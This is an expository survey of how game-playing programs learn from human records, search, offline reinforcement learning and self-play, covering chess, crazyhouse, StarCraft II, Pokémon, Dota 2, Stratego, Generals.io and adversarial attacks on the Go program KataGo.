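Leela-CF was rated 2374 when it played its policy's top move and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. Ruoss's network, the fixed point for the scale, was at 2299. According to an earlier report from the Leela project, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), part of the difference is that the project aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wanted to see how well a network could absorb a search algorithm.

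Leela-CF also became stronger than the network that produced its training games. This was possible because that network played the games using search, which made it much stronger than it was alone. In Ruoss's tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2292 using only its policy and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. A network trained on games played with search can exceed the first rating without getting near the second. AlphaZero repeats this process many times, training its network on the results of its own search. Leela-CF was also nearly twice the size of the network that generated its games, so search doesn't account for all of its advantage.

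In preliminary tests, Monroe and colleagues found that students were almost equally strong whether their training games came from this type of network or an older one. They concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than its type of network.

Imitating a search is still not quite the right training for a player that doesn't search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the most-searched move isn't always best for a player that can't calculate the follow-up. Such a player also reaches positions that never came up in the teacher's games. They therefore trained Leela's released Chessformer further by having it play itself without search and rewarding good results. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 Elo points.

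That small gain doesn't show that the network was close to its limit, because the training was short. The 17-point figure is also probably a slight overestimate, since it was the best result from many settings. Training the network to solve chess puzzles instead raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 258 points. Getting better at imitating correct answers in one kind of position can therefore make a player much worse overall.

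### When a predictor is used to win

One way to seek stronger play from a model that predicts players is to ask it for the moves that appear in games they go on to win. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect predictor can choose badly when used this way, because it predicts that the rest of the game will go as it went for the players in its training data, mistakes included.

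One example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Choosing a heart first wins half the time, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose the training data comes from people who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to choose two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, one third started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart.

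A model that copies the winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who started that way went on to choose two more diamonds. The model usually avoids this best opening because other players would make mistakes later, even though the model would not. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games. A low temperature hurts here because the model would always start with a heart and win only half its games.

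Something similar could happen in chess with a sacrifice that works only if the player finds several accurate moves afterwards. If most people in the training games missed those moves, the model would rate the sacrifice as bad even if it could find the moves itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. More games from the same players wouldn't remove it, because the model already predicts those players correctly.

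Hidden information causes a related error. If a trader uses private information to profit on every trade, a model that copies the trades without that information will buy or sell more or less at random. It will still predict a profit, because every trade in its training data made one. A chess imitator might make a milder version of this mistake. Strong players seldom give up a queen without calculating the consequences, so a model that gives one up without calculating may overestimate its position afterwards.

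Both problems shrink when the model trains on its own games. In the card game, its first round of play includes more successful diamond openings, so copying the winners of that round raises the chance of starting with a diamond from one third to one half. Further rounds raise it to two thirds and then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches the best possible policy, provided the model initially gives every action some chance. The proof assumes that the rest of the game stays the same, so it doesn't cover an opponent who adapts.

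Another test of the idea used noughts and crosses, with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model scored 57% when it went first. Asking it for winning play raised this to 71%, and two rounds of training on its own games raised it to 83%. That is still poor for such a simple game, but the model improved without any better players to copy. AlphaGo Zero's training doesn't need better players either, because it evaluates positions by how the program itself goes on to play them.

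## Adding search or rewards to human games without self-play

A program that imitates human players can surpass them without training on its own games. It can search ahead during play, or it can use the results in the human records to learn which moves tend to win. Search brought Allie to grandmaster strength in blitz chess and helped CrazyAra, a program for the chess variant crazyhouse, win a short match against a world champion.

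### CrazyAra

In crazyhouse, a captured piece changes sides, and its new owner can later drop it on an empty square instead of making a normal move. Pieces never leave the game for good, so players have more options than in chess, and fewer than 1% of human games end in a draw.

In *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level*, Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019) trained CrazyAra's network on 569,537 Lichess games. Both players in each game were rated at least 2000, and the average rating was about 2280. Many of the games were poor because 45% gave each player only one minute. Players blundered as their time ran out, and some won on the clock from lost positions.

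The network resembled AlphaZero's and learned to predict the move and the winner. In training, errors about the winner counted a hundredth as much as errors about the move, as with AlphaGo Zero's human-trained comparison player. After a day and a half of training, the network predicted 60.4% of the moves in games held back for testing. Its input was the current position alone. In the journal version of the crazyhouse study, Czech, Willig and colleagues (2020) say that adding earlier positions would lead the network to imitate the habits of whoever was playing, although Maia-3 gained accuracy from them.

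CrazyAra chose its moves with MCTS, using the same PUCT rule as AlphaGo Zero, but never trained on games against itself. In December 2018 it won four of five informal games against Justin Tan, the 2017 world champion, with five minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. Tan's rating was more than 400 points above the average in the training games, so a player with that average rating would expect to score about 9% against him.

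CrazyAra's 4–1 win over Tan is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A player equal to Tan would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Moving first is also a bigger advantage in crazyhouse than in chess, and White won four of the games, three of them with CrazyAra as White. Czech and colleagues conclude only that CrazyAra plays at the level of the strongest humans.

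Search contributed a lot to CrazyAra's strength. When it ran 1,600 simulations per move, it won 80 of 100 games against an opponent that used the same network but ran 800. With 2,400 simulations, it won 93.

But the search could still miss good moves that the network rated as unlikely. In one test position, White could avoid checkmate only by dropping a knight where a pawn could take it. The network gave this move a probability of 0.003%, ranking it 53rd among 73 legal moves, and the standard search hadn't tried it after 10,000 simulations. Czech and colleagues later raised the probability of all checking moves, which helped the search find it. This change came from human knowledge of crazyhouse rather than from the game records.

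The team also tested a later version of CrazyAra on a laptop processor against 13 other crazyhouse engines. It won at least nine games out of ten against 12 of them but lost all ten to Stockfish, which examined 4.6 million positions a second, compared with CrazyAra's 330.

### What self-play added to CrazyAra

Czech and colleagues first tried stronger training games, using 121,571 that Stockfish had played against itself to train a version called CrazyAraFish. It won three games against Stockfish, drew one and lost six. But it also ran on a graphics card, had more time per move and started from more balanced openings, so the better result wasn't all due to the new training games.

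Czech's 2019 master's thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, then added self-play. Starting from the human-trained network, CrazyAra played a million games against itself over 18 days on three GPUs. In a tournament where every version ran 800 simulations per move, the best version finished about 370 Elo points above the starting network, which corresponds to an expected score of 89% against it. Because both used the same search, the difference is a fairly clean measure of what self-play training added.

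CrazyAra then beat a newer version of Stockfish by 61 wins to 36, with three draws. Better software and a graphics card also helped, letting it examine at least 7,000 positions a second.

Self-play also changed CrazyAra's openings. The two that people played most often soon became rare, mainly because White won them so consistently. A model trained only to imitate human games would have kept playing them as often as people did.

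### Search with a KL penalty

Maia's developers found that search made their models worse at predicting human moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result with different search settings. The paper's method, piKL, searches with the KL penalty described earlier, which pulls the program towards human play.

As before, p(a) and h(a) are the program's and the human probabilities for move a. If Q(a) is the move's estimated value, the program maximises

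Σ p(a) Q(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/h(a)).

At the best p, moving a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. This means that Q(a) − λ ln(p(a)/h(a)) has the same value, C, for every move. Solving for p gives p(a) = h(a) exp((Q(a) − C)/λ), and because C is the same for all moves,

p(a) ∝ h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people play move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, and A has a value of 0 and B a value of 1. The formula multiplies B's 0.3 by exp(1/λ) and leaves A's 0.7 unchanged. Dividing each result by their sum gives the program's policy.

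| λ | A's weight | B's weight | Plays A | Plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.332 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.815 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 44.5 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

At λ = 1, the program's expected value is 0.54 and its penalty is 0.12, which leaves 0.42. Copying people exactly would give 0.30. Always playing B would give −0.20, because the penalty of 1.20 would exceed the value of 1.

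The formula never selects a move that has a human probability of zero, however good the move is. A move that people play once in 10,000 times must have a value 8.3λ higher than one they play 40% of the time to become equally likely. At λ = 0.2, that is a difference of 1.66 on a scale from −1 to +1. A strong penalty would therefore have ruled out a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

Ordinary MCTS already has a similar penalty, because its bonus is larger for moves to which the policy gives high probability. For a given number of simulations, the constant c_puct controls how closely the search stays to the human policy. The two policies swap places in this penalty, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly. Jacob and colleagues could therefore use MCTS unchanged in chess and Go and adjust only c_puct.

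### Results in four games

In chess, Jacob and colleagues added 50 simulations per move to three of the original Maia models. In Go, they did the same with a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how many human moves each model predicted correctly.

| Players predicted | No search | Best c_puct | Weakest pull (c_puct = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100s | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
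| Chess, 1500s | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, 1900s | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

In chess, search improved predictions most for the strongest players, as it did in Carlson's later work on Matilda. Weighting human moves too lightly made predictions worse for every group of players, which probably explains why Maia's developers saw accuracy fall.

The gains in strength were much larger. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search, and it still predicted human moves better. However, both sides sampled their moves at a temperature of 1, which can make an imitator far weaker than the people it learned from. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program against humans in these games. They expected search to help Maia match the 1900-rated players it had fallen short of, a level far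 below superhuman play.

Diplomacy needed a different kind of search. Seven players compete for control of Europe by writing secret orders and revealing them at the same time, and in the *no-press* version they can't exchange messages. (Later agents that do negotiate build on piKL.) On each turn, piKL worked as follows:

1. A policy trained on human games suggested up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
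2. Each simulated player chose one at random, using the human probabilities and how well each option had done so far.
3. A value network that had also learned from human games estimated how good the result was for each player.
4. After 512 rounds, the program drew its real orders from its average policy over all the rounds.

One piKL agent played in games with six copies of the imitation policy. Seven equal players would each average 14.3% of the points. With λ = 0.1, piKL scored 21.1% and predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy did. With λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for the same search with no penalty, so staying slightly closer to human play made it stronger against these opponents. In a more varied group of agents, it scored 32.9%, compared with 31.7% without the penalty, a difference too small to mean much.

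In Hanabi, the players are partners who see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a limited number of hints. Jacob and colleagues trained a policy on about 236,000 human games. For each possible action, their search simulated the rest of the game, assuming both players would follow this policy, then applied the piKL formula. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as plain imitation and scored much higher when paired with itself, though that pairing doesn't test how well it would play with a person.

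### Offline reinforcement learning

A program can also learn from results during training, without searching when it plays. Like imitation, *offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of recorded games, but it tries to improve on the players in them. A common method imitates good moves more than bad ones. The program estimates each move's *advantage*, its value minus the average value of the policy's moves. It then multiplies the usual penalty, −ln p, by a weight that depends on the advantage.

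In the example above, the average value of human play is 0.3, so A has an advantage of −0.3 and B has +0.7. Giving every move a weight of 1 produces plain imitation. If moves with a negative advantage get a weight of 0, the program learns to play only B. Weighting each move by exp(advantage/λ) produces exactly the piKL policy, given enough data, so at λ = 1 the program would play B 54% of the time.

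Without self-play, the weak point is the value estimates. A program that overestimates a rare move will learn to play it more. In self-play it would then lose games with the move and correct its estimate, but a fixed set of game records can't provide that correction.

### StarCraft II

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested offline learning on 1.4 million human games of StarCraft II, a real-time war game. Players see only what is near their own units and have roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. The training games came from the top 22% of players.

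| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Built-in "very hard" opponent | 1,000 |
| Imitation | 1,380 |
| Imitation, then extra training on wins by top players | 1,485 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, two versions | 1,548 and 1,563 |
| Policy and value from human games, with MCTS during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 |

Offline reinforcement learning beat plain imitation by up to 183 points, but it beat the better imitator by only 63 to 78. AlphaStar Final, DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program, learned first from human games and then from self-play. Its rating before self-play was 1,545, and further training on new games added over 1,400 points. AlphaStar Final also used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the offline agents, so the gap between them doesn't show how the methods compare with equal computing power.

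When the program updated its value estimates to match its own changing policy, it improved at first and then got worse. The successful versions kept using estimates of how the game would go between human players. Most standard offline methods did no better than imitation, and one won no games against the built-in opponent.

Search improved play but didn't work as a source of training targets, because the policy soon narrowed to a few actions whose values the program had overestimated. A network trained to copy the searching agent was weaker than that agent, even with search added. AlphaGo Zero had repeated this cycle of copying and searching thousands of times and kept improving, but it could search with exact rules and play new games that exposed its mistakes.

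More human games of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much, because an imitator trained on a tenth of the existing games did almost as well. An imitator trained on only the best players' games did worse, winning 65% of its games against the built-in opponent, compared with 84% for one trained on all the games.

### Pokémon

Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, used records of 475,000 human battles from the website Pokémon Showdown. Each player brings a team that the opponent discovers only during the battle, and chance affects many of the moves. The website saves battles from a spectator's view, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each player knew, partly by guessing the hidden teams.

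Their programs played without search. In tests against a smaller imitation model, different versions of offline reinforcement learning did about equally well, and significantly better than imitation. Against people, the best program trained only on human battles was an intermediate player, with an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on which of four editions of the game it was playing.

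Grigsby and colleagues then had their programs play one another with deliberately unusual teams, and added these battles to the human ones. The final version had an estimated 64% to 80% chance of beating a random human opponent, which placed it among the top 10% of active accounts. The very best players have a 74% to 90% chance.

Self-play battles produced only part of this improvement. The final version also trained on 50,000 new human battles and used a better method of estimating values. The kind of self-play also mattered. Self-play with realistic teams and recent copies of a single model made the program much better at beating itself but not consistently better against people. In replays, it played as though its human opponent were another copy of the model.

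*Metamon*, the project's public code and data collection, now includes over 20 million records from self-play and over 5 million reconstructed from human battles. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025), which drew more than 100 teams, still found considerable gaps between specialist programs and elite players. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for two-against-two battles, trained its first policy on 122,804 human battles and then moved on to self-play with search.

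### What self-play supplies

Self-play can give a program rewards for winning, training targets improved by search, an unlimited supply of new positions, and opponents that improve as it does. Programs trained only on human games can also get rewards for winning, because the game records include results. The table shows which systems had the other three.

| System | Learned from results | Search-improved targets | Unlimited new positions | Improving opponents | Outcome |
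|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrazyAra, human games only | Yes | No | No | No | Beat a world champion 4–1 |
| StarCraft II, offline | Yes | No | No | No | About 1,400 Elo below AlphaStar Final |
| Pokémon, human battles only | Yes | No | No | No | Intermediate player |
| Pokémon with self-play battles | Yes | No | In batches | In batches | Top 10% of accounts |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Beat a 2-dan professional 5–0 |
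| Generals.io agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | First of over 5,000 players |
| CrazyAra after self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gained about 370 Elo |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |

Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid trained an agent by simple self-play, without the imitation stage that earlier programs had used. The agent reached the top of the leaderboard, which suggests that neither human games nor search-improved targets are always necessary.

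CrazyAra's match suggests that self-play isn't always necessary either, at least for beating a champion in fast games. But CrazyAra had the exact rules and could search during play. Its search simulated moves for both sides, so it faced a simulated opponent on every turn, though its network never learned from these simulations. The StarCraft and Pokémon programs that learned directly from results had no such search.

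The human players in CrazyAra's training games were also trying to beat each other, and had presumably dropped openings and tactics that kept losing. A program trained on their games benefits from that competition without taking part in it.

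## Opponents in self-play: cycles, hidden information and blind spots

A program in self-play always has an opponent of its own strength, but that opponent also has the same weaknesses. This arrangement produced steady progress for AlphaZero. In other games, a program can beat each of its earlier versions in turn without improving. Even a very strong program can keep a serious weakness because its copies never exploit it.

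### Going round in circles

Suppose a program always plays rock. When it trains against itself, it learns to play paper, which beats rock. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version wins every game against the previous one, so ratings based only on these matches would keep rising, even though the fourth version is identical to the first. All of them have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

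Cycles are a bigger danger when players hide information or move at the same time, because a predictable player is then easy to beat. In poker, if opponents always fold to a large bet, the best reply is to bluff constantly. The best reply to constant bluffing is to call, and the best reply to constant calling is to stop bluffing. Good players bluff some of the time, but a program that always switches to the best reply to the latest version of itself moves between the extremes and misses that mixture.

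One remedy, *fictitious play*, dates from 1951. Each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all the earlier ones. If the program starts with a single rock and switches only when another move is strictly better, it then plays paper three times, scissors six times and rock nine times. After ten rounds, the average is 10% rock, 30% paper and 60% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.3. Exploitability falls to 0.13 after 46 rounds and 0.026 after 1,000. Only the average improves. The latest strategy is still a single move that anyone could beat, so the program has to play the average.

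Straka, Lisý and Schmid, in their 2026 paper on Generals.io, describe a second family of methods, which keep a population of strategies. The program computes an equilibrium among the strategies it has so far, then trains a new one to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with only rock adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the program next adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further strategy can beat it.

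A KL penalty instead softens each reply. Suppose the reference policy, h, is random play, and the reply follows the formula from piKL, p ∝ h exp(Q/λ), where Q is here a move's expected result against the current strategy. If that strategy plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, Q is 0 for rock, +0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. The unpenalised reply is paper every time. With λ = 1, the penalised reply is 33% rock, 42% paper and 25% scissors. If the program starts with the half-rock strategy and replaces its strategy with the penalised reply three times, its exploitability falls from 0.25 to 0.09, 0.08 and then 0.05, and it keeps falling with further repetitions.

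With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.5, the replies are too strong and the program circles the equilibrium without settling. It settles again if it moves only halfway towards each new reply, so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

In rock-paper-scissors, random play is the equilibrium, so the penalty doesn't pull the program away from it. In most games random play is terrible, and a program with a constant penalty for departing from it would stay too random. Training has to weaken the penalty over time or change the reference policy.

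### AlphaStar's human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used both human games and a large population of opponents (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). StarCraft has hidden information and strategies that beat one another in cycles. For example, an early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy but lose to one who prepares defences.

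AlphaStar's training used human games in three ways:

1. It began with imitation, on 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. The resulting policy ranked above about 84% of human players.
2. During self-play, a KL penalty held the program close to this imitation policy.
3. The program often received a summary of the strategy from a human game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and earned a reward for following it.

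After 44 days of self-play, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server with each of StarCraft's three races. That is grandmaster level, but not superhuman in the sense of beating the best humans.

The team measured the value of the human games in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. On an Elo scale specific to that experiment, the version that used the games in all three ways reached 1,540, and a version that used none reached 149. Starting from the imitation policy recovered much of the difference, and the KL penalty and the strategy summaries added more. Human games were therefore useful well after the program had learned the basics. Each run had a fixed amount of training, so the result shows that self-play alone was much slower, but it doesn't show whether self-play would have passed 149 with more training.

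Human games help with exploration because a program may get no reward in a long game until it has made many sensible choices in a row. If a strategy needs 20 specific choices, each from ten options, random play would find it about once in 10^20 games. A program that imitates human players and makes each choice correctly 70% of the time would complete it about once in 1,250 games, which is often enough to test through self-play whether the strategy wins.

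The KL penalty and the strategy summaries also keep strategies in use after they stop working against the program's current copies. Without them, the program might drop a surprise attack once its latest version can defend against it, and then gradually lose that defense.

### The league

AlphaStar's *league* was a second way of avoiding forgotten weaknesses. It consisted of three kinds of program, along with frozen copies of them from earlier in training:

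- *Main agents*, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. They spent about a third of their games on self-play and most of the rest on frozen copies from the league.
- *Main exploiters* trained only against the main agents. They didn't need to be good all-round players, just to find something that beat the current main agents.
- *League exploiters* trained against the whole league, looking for weaknesses that its members shared.

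The main agents played most often against the opponents they beat least often. If a main agent beat a past opponent with probability x, it played that opponent with a frequency proportional to (1 − x)². It played an opponent it beat half the time 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time.

Exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation policy. This let them look for a different weakness instead of refining their attack on the one they had just found, and human games therefore shaped the opponents as well as the main agents.

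In the small experiment, plain self-play reached almost the same Elo rating as a mixture of self-play and past opponents, 1,519 compared with 1,540. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions was 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, and the ratings barely reflected this forgetting. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824, so training against opponents that practised beating them made the main agents better in general.

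### OpenAI Five, without human games

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, without training on any human games. In a game of about 45 minutes, the program made around 20,000 choices for each of its five characters. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also reports that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

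The program used a much simpler method than a league to deal with cycles. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, more often those it still had trouble beating.

The team replaced human games with other kinds of human help. They gave the program small rewards for progress during a game, such as collecting gold or killing enemies, and chose the size of each reward. They also varied the starting conditions of training games. Roshan, a powerful monster, sometimes had much less health, so that a weak program could kill it and learn that doing so was worthwhile. The program bought items according to hand-written rules.

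OpenAI Five took ten months to train and played a reduced version of Dota, with only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It reached a superhuman level in a very long game without human examples, but its developers supplied plenty of human knowledge about what counts as progress in Dota.

### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego is a better test of hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, then tries to capture the other's flag. When one piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. A player can arrange the pieces in over 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas Hold'em. Earlier search methods for poker reasoned about every possible hidden hand, but reasoning about every possible Stratego arrangement is impossible.

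DeepMind's DeepNash also learned without human games. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (*Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning*, 2022) trained it with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Once its policy had converged, that policy became the new reference and another round of training began. The penalty therefore damped the cycles in each round without tying the program to its first reference. Playing without search, DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached the site's top three, but the best human players remained stronger.

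Ataraxos overtook them. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) trained it from random play, penalizing it for diverging from a policy that picks a random piece and then a random legal move for that piece. They used a strong penalty and large updates early in training, then reduced both together.

The rock-paper-scissors example shows why the two have to match. Reducing the penalty too slowly left Ataraxos weak, while reducing it too quickly brought fast early gains, after which the program's play became less varied, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Variety matters in Stratego because a player who always hides the flag in the same place gives away its location, the most important secret in the game.

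Ataraxos also searches before each move:

1. A separate network, trained on self-play games, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program samples many possible arrangements from it.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides.
3. The value network evaluates the positions it reaches, and the program averages the results for each candidate.
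4. The program shifts its policy towards the better moves, with the same kind of penalty as in training, and draws its move from the result.

This procedure avoids listing every arrangement, but it assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces much as Ataraxos would. If a person does something very different, the sampled arrangements may be misleading. Sokota and colleagues trained the network that predicts the hidden pieces with parts of it randomly switched off, to help it cope better with unfamiliar play.

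The team tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. That margin is unusually wide for Stratego, because strong players have to take risks and often lose games to weaker ones. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

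The match with Niemeijer is better evidence about exploitability than most games between people and programs. It lasted three weeks, he knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee, so he had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. But a person who plays 20 games can't search nearly as thoroughly as a program that trains on millions, so Ataraxos could still be highly exploitable.

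Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. The main run used 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, and the network that guesses hidden pieces trained on four of them for another four days. The main run used about a thirtieth of DeepNash's self-play games and a five-hundredth of its computing cost. A fast simulator explains part of the saving, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game. Neither program used human examples, so they don't explain the saving.

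### Two Generals.io agents

Two programs by the same lead developer can be compared on Generals.io. Players expand across a grid, most of which they can't see, and try to capture the opponent's general. Straka and Schmid's 2025 agent, zero v3, first imitated expert replays, then trained against itself and a population of three models, with extra rewards for progress. It reached the top 25 on the public ladder and won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, a program built from hand-written rules.

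The 2026 agent started from random play, trained only against its current self, and received rewards only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it was far stronger.

| Opponent | 2026 agent's wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa, widely considered the best human player ever | 189 | 67 |
| shimatetsu, the other highest-rated human | 32 | 18 |
| Human.exe | 13 | 0 |
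| zero v3 | 22 | 1 |

The single loss to zero v3 came from a connection failure. The comparison shows that the 2026 agent didn't need human replays. It doesn't show that replays held the earlier agent back, because the new agent also had a different type of network and a faster simulator, and Straka, Lisý and Schmid didn't test the new design starting from human replays. The new simulator ran about 4,900 times as fast on a single graphics processor as the old one had on an ordinary processor.

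Making the first games short solved the exploration problem. With the generals at their normal distance, at least 17 steps apart, a random player almost never wins by capturing one. Training began with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The program moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its test games against random play.

In a smaller experiment, extra rewards for progress also gave an advantage of 150 Elo points after a day, but only 90 after two days. This fits the idea that such rewards, like human examples, mostly save time, although two days is too short to show that the advantage would disappear.

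The 2026 agent had no league, but the version that played online used weights averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. On average, it was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights. Straka, Lisý and Schmid suggest that averaging preserves replies to opponents the program has stopped meeting. That is plausible, but averaging also smooths out random changes between rounds, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

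The large games used human data in very different amounts:

| Program | Human games | Training opponents | Level against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | At the start and throughout | League with exploiters | Above 99.8% of players |
| OpenAI Five | None | Current self, some past versions | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| DeepNash | None | Itself, with a penalty | Top three on Gravon |
| Ataraxos | None | Itself, with a penalty | Beat a four-time champion 15–1, with 4 draws |
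| zero v3 | At the start | Itself and a small population | Top 25 on the ladder |
| 2026 Generals.io agent | None | Current self only | First on the ladder |

Human games are not necessary for superhuman play in long games or games with hidden information. StarCraft remains the best case for using them, since an experiment with AlphaStar measured their effect directly and the effect was enormous. But the two most recent programs needed neither human games nor a league, and AlphaStar's extra components may partly have made up for self-play methods that were harder to keep stable in 2019.

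### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

None of these results shows how a program would fare against an opponent designed to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, a self-play Go program far stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary used much the same methods as AlphaZero, except that its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore look for positions in which KataGo would make a mistake, even if a sensible player would not. It trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo and needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

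The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman level. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. But the adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo easily beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors.

The adversary wins with a *cyclic attack*. It lets KataGo build a chain of stones that loops around some of the adversary's own stones, then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo rates the chain as safe until it can no longer avoid capture. A human player would usually notice the danger many moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

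Ordinary self-play missed this weakness because both sides used the same network. When one side built a loop, the other also evaluated it as safe and did not attack it. The loop then survived, so the result of the game seemed to confirm the evaluation. Setting up the attack also takes a long series of otherwise poor moves, so random exploration would seldom find it.

Search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it helps only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture itself. The adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, thousands of times as many as AlphaGo Zero used.

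Exploiters in AlphaStar's league served the same purpose as this adversary, and a league might have found the attack during training. But an exploiter finds one weakness at a time, and fixing it doesn't guarantee that the others are gone.

### Attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For each, the researchers trained a new adversary against the improved program, which is a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

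| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions with cyclic attacks that people had set up | 91% |
| Repeatedly training an adversary, then training KataGo to beat it | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer | 78% |

KataGo's developers had adopted the first defence themselves. It worked well against the original adversary, but the new adversary found another version of the cyclic attack. The second defence resembles a league in which the exploiters keep returning, and it too stopped only attacks the program had already faced.

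The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. The network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have trouble recognising that a chain of stones joins up into a large loop. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

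As of that study, no defence withstood an adversary trained specifically to beat it. The defences made attacks more difficult, though, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat. Most of the successful new attacks were still cyclic, even though the programs had trained on many cyclic attacks. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular loops without learning the general rule, which a person can grasp after seeing a few games.

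### Missing the perfect line

KataGo's weakness is easiest to see when someone attacks it. In small games that computers have solved completely, researchers can also check a program's moves against perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu did this for Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, using AlphaZero's method of self-play with MCTS.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular bar of chocolate and eating it, along with everything above it and to its right. The bottom-left square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. If eating just the top-right corner wins, the first player can do that. If it loses, the second player has a winning reply, but that move would also have removed the corner, so the first player could have opened with it.

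This argument proves that a winning move exists but doesn't identify it. On a square bar, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such simple rule is known for rectangular bars in general.

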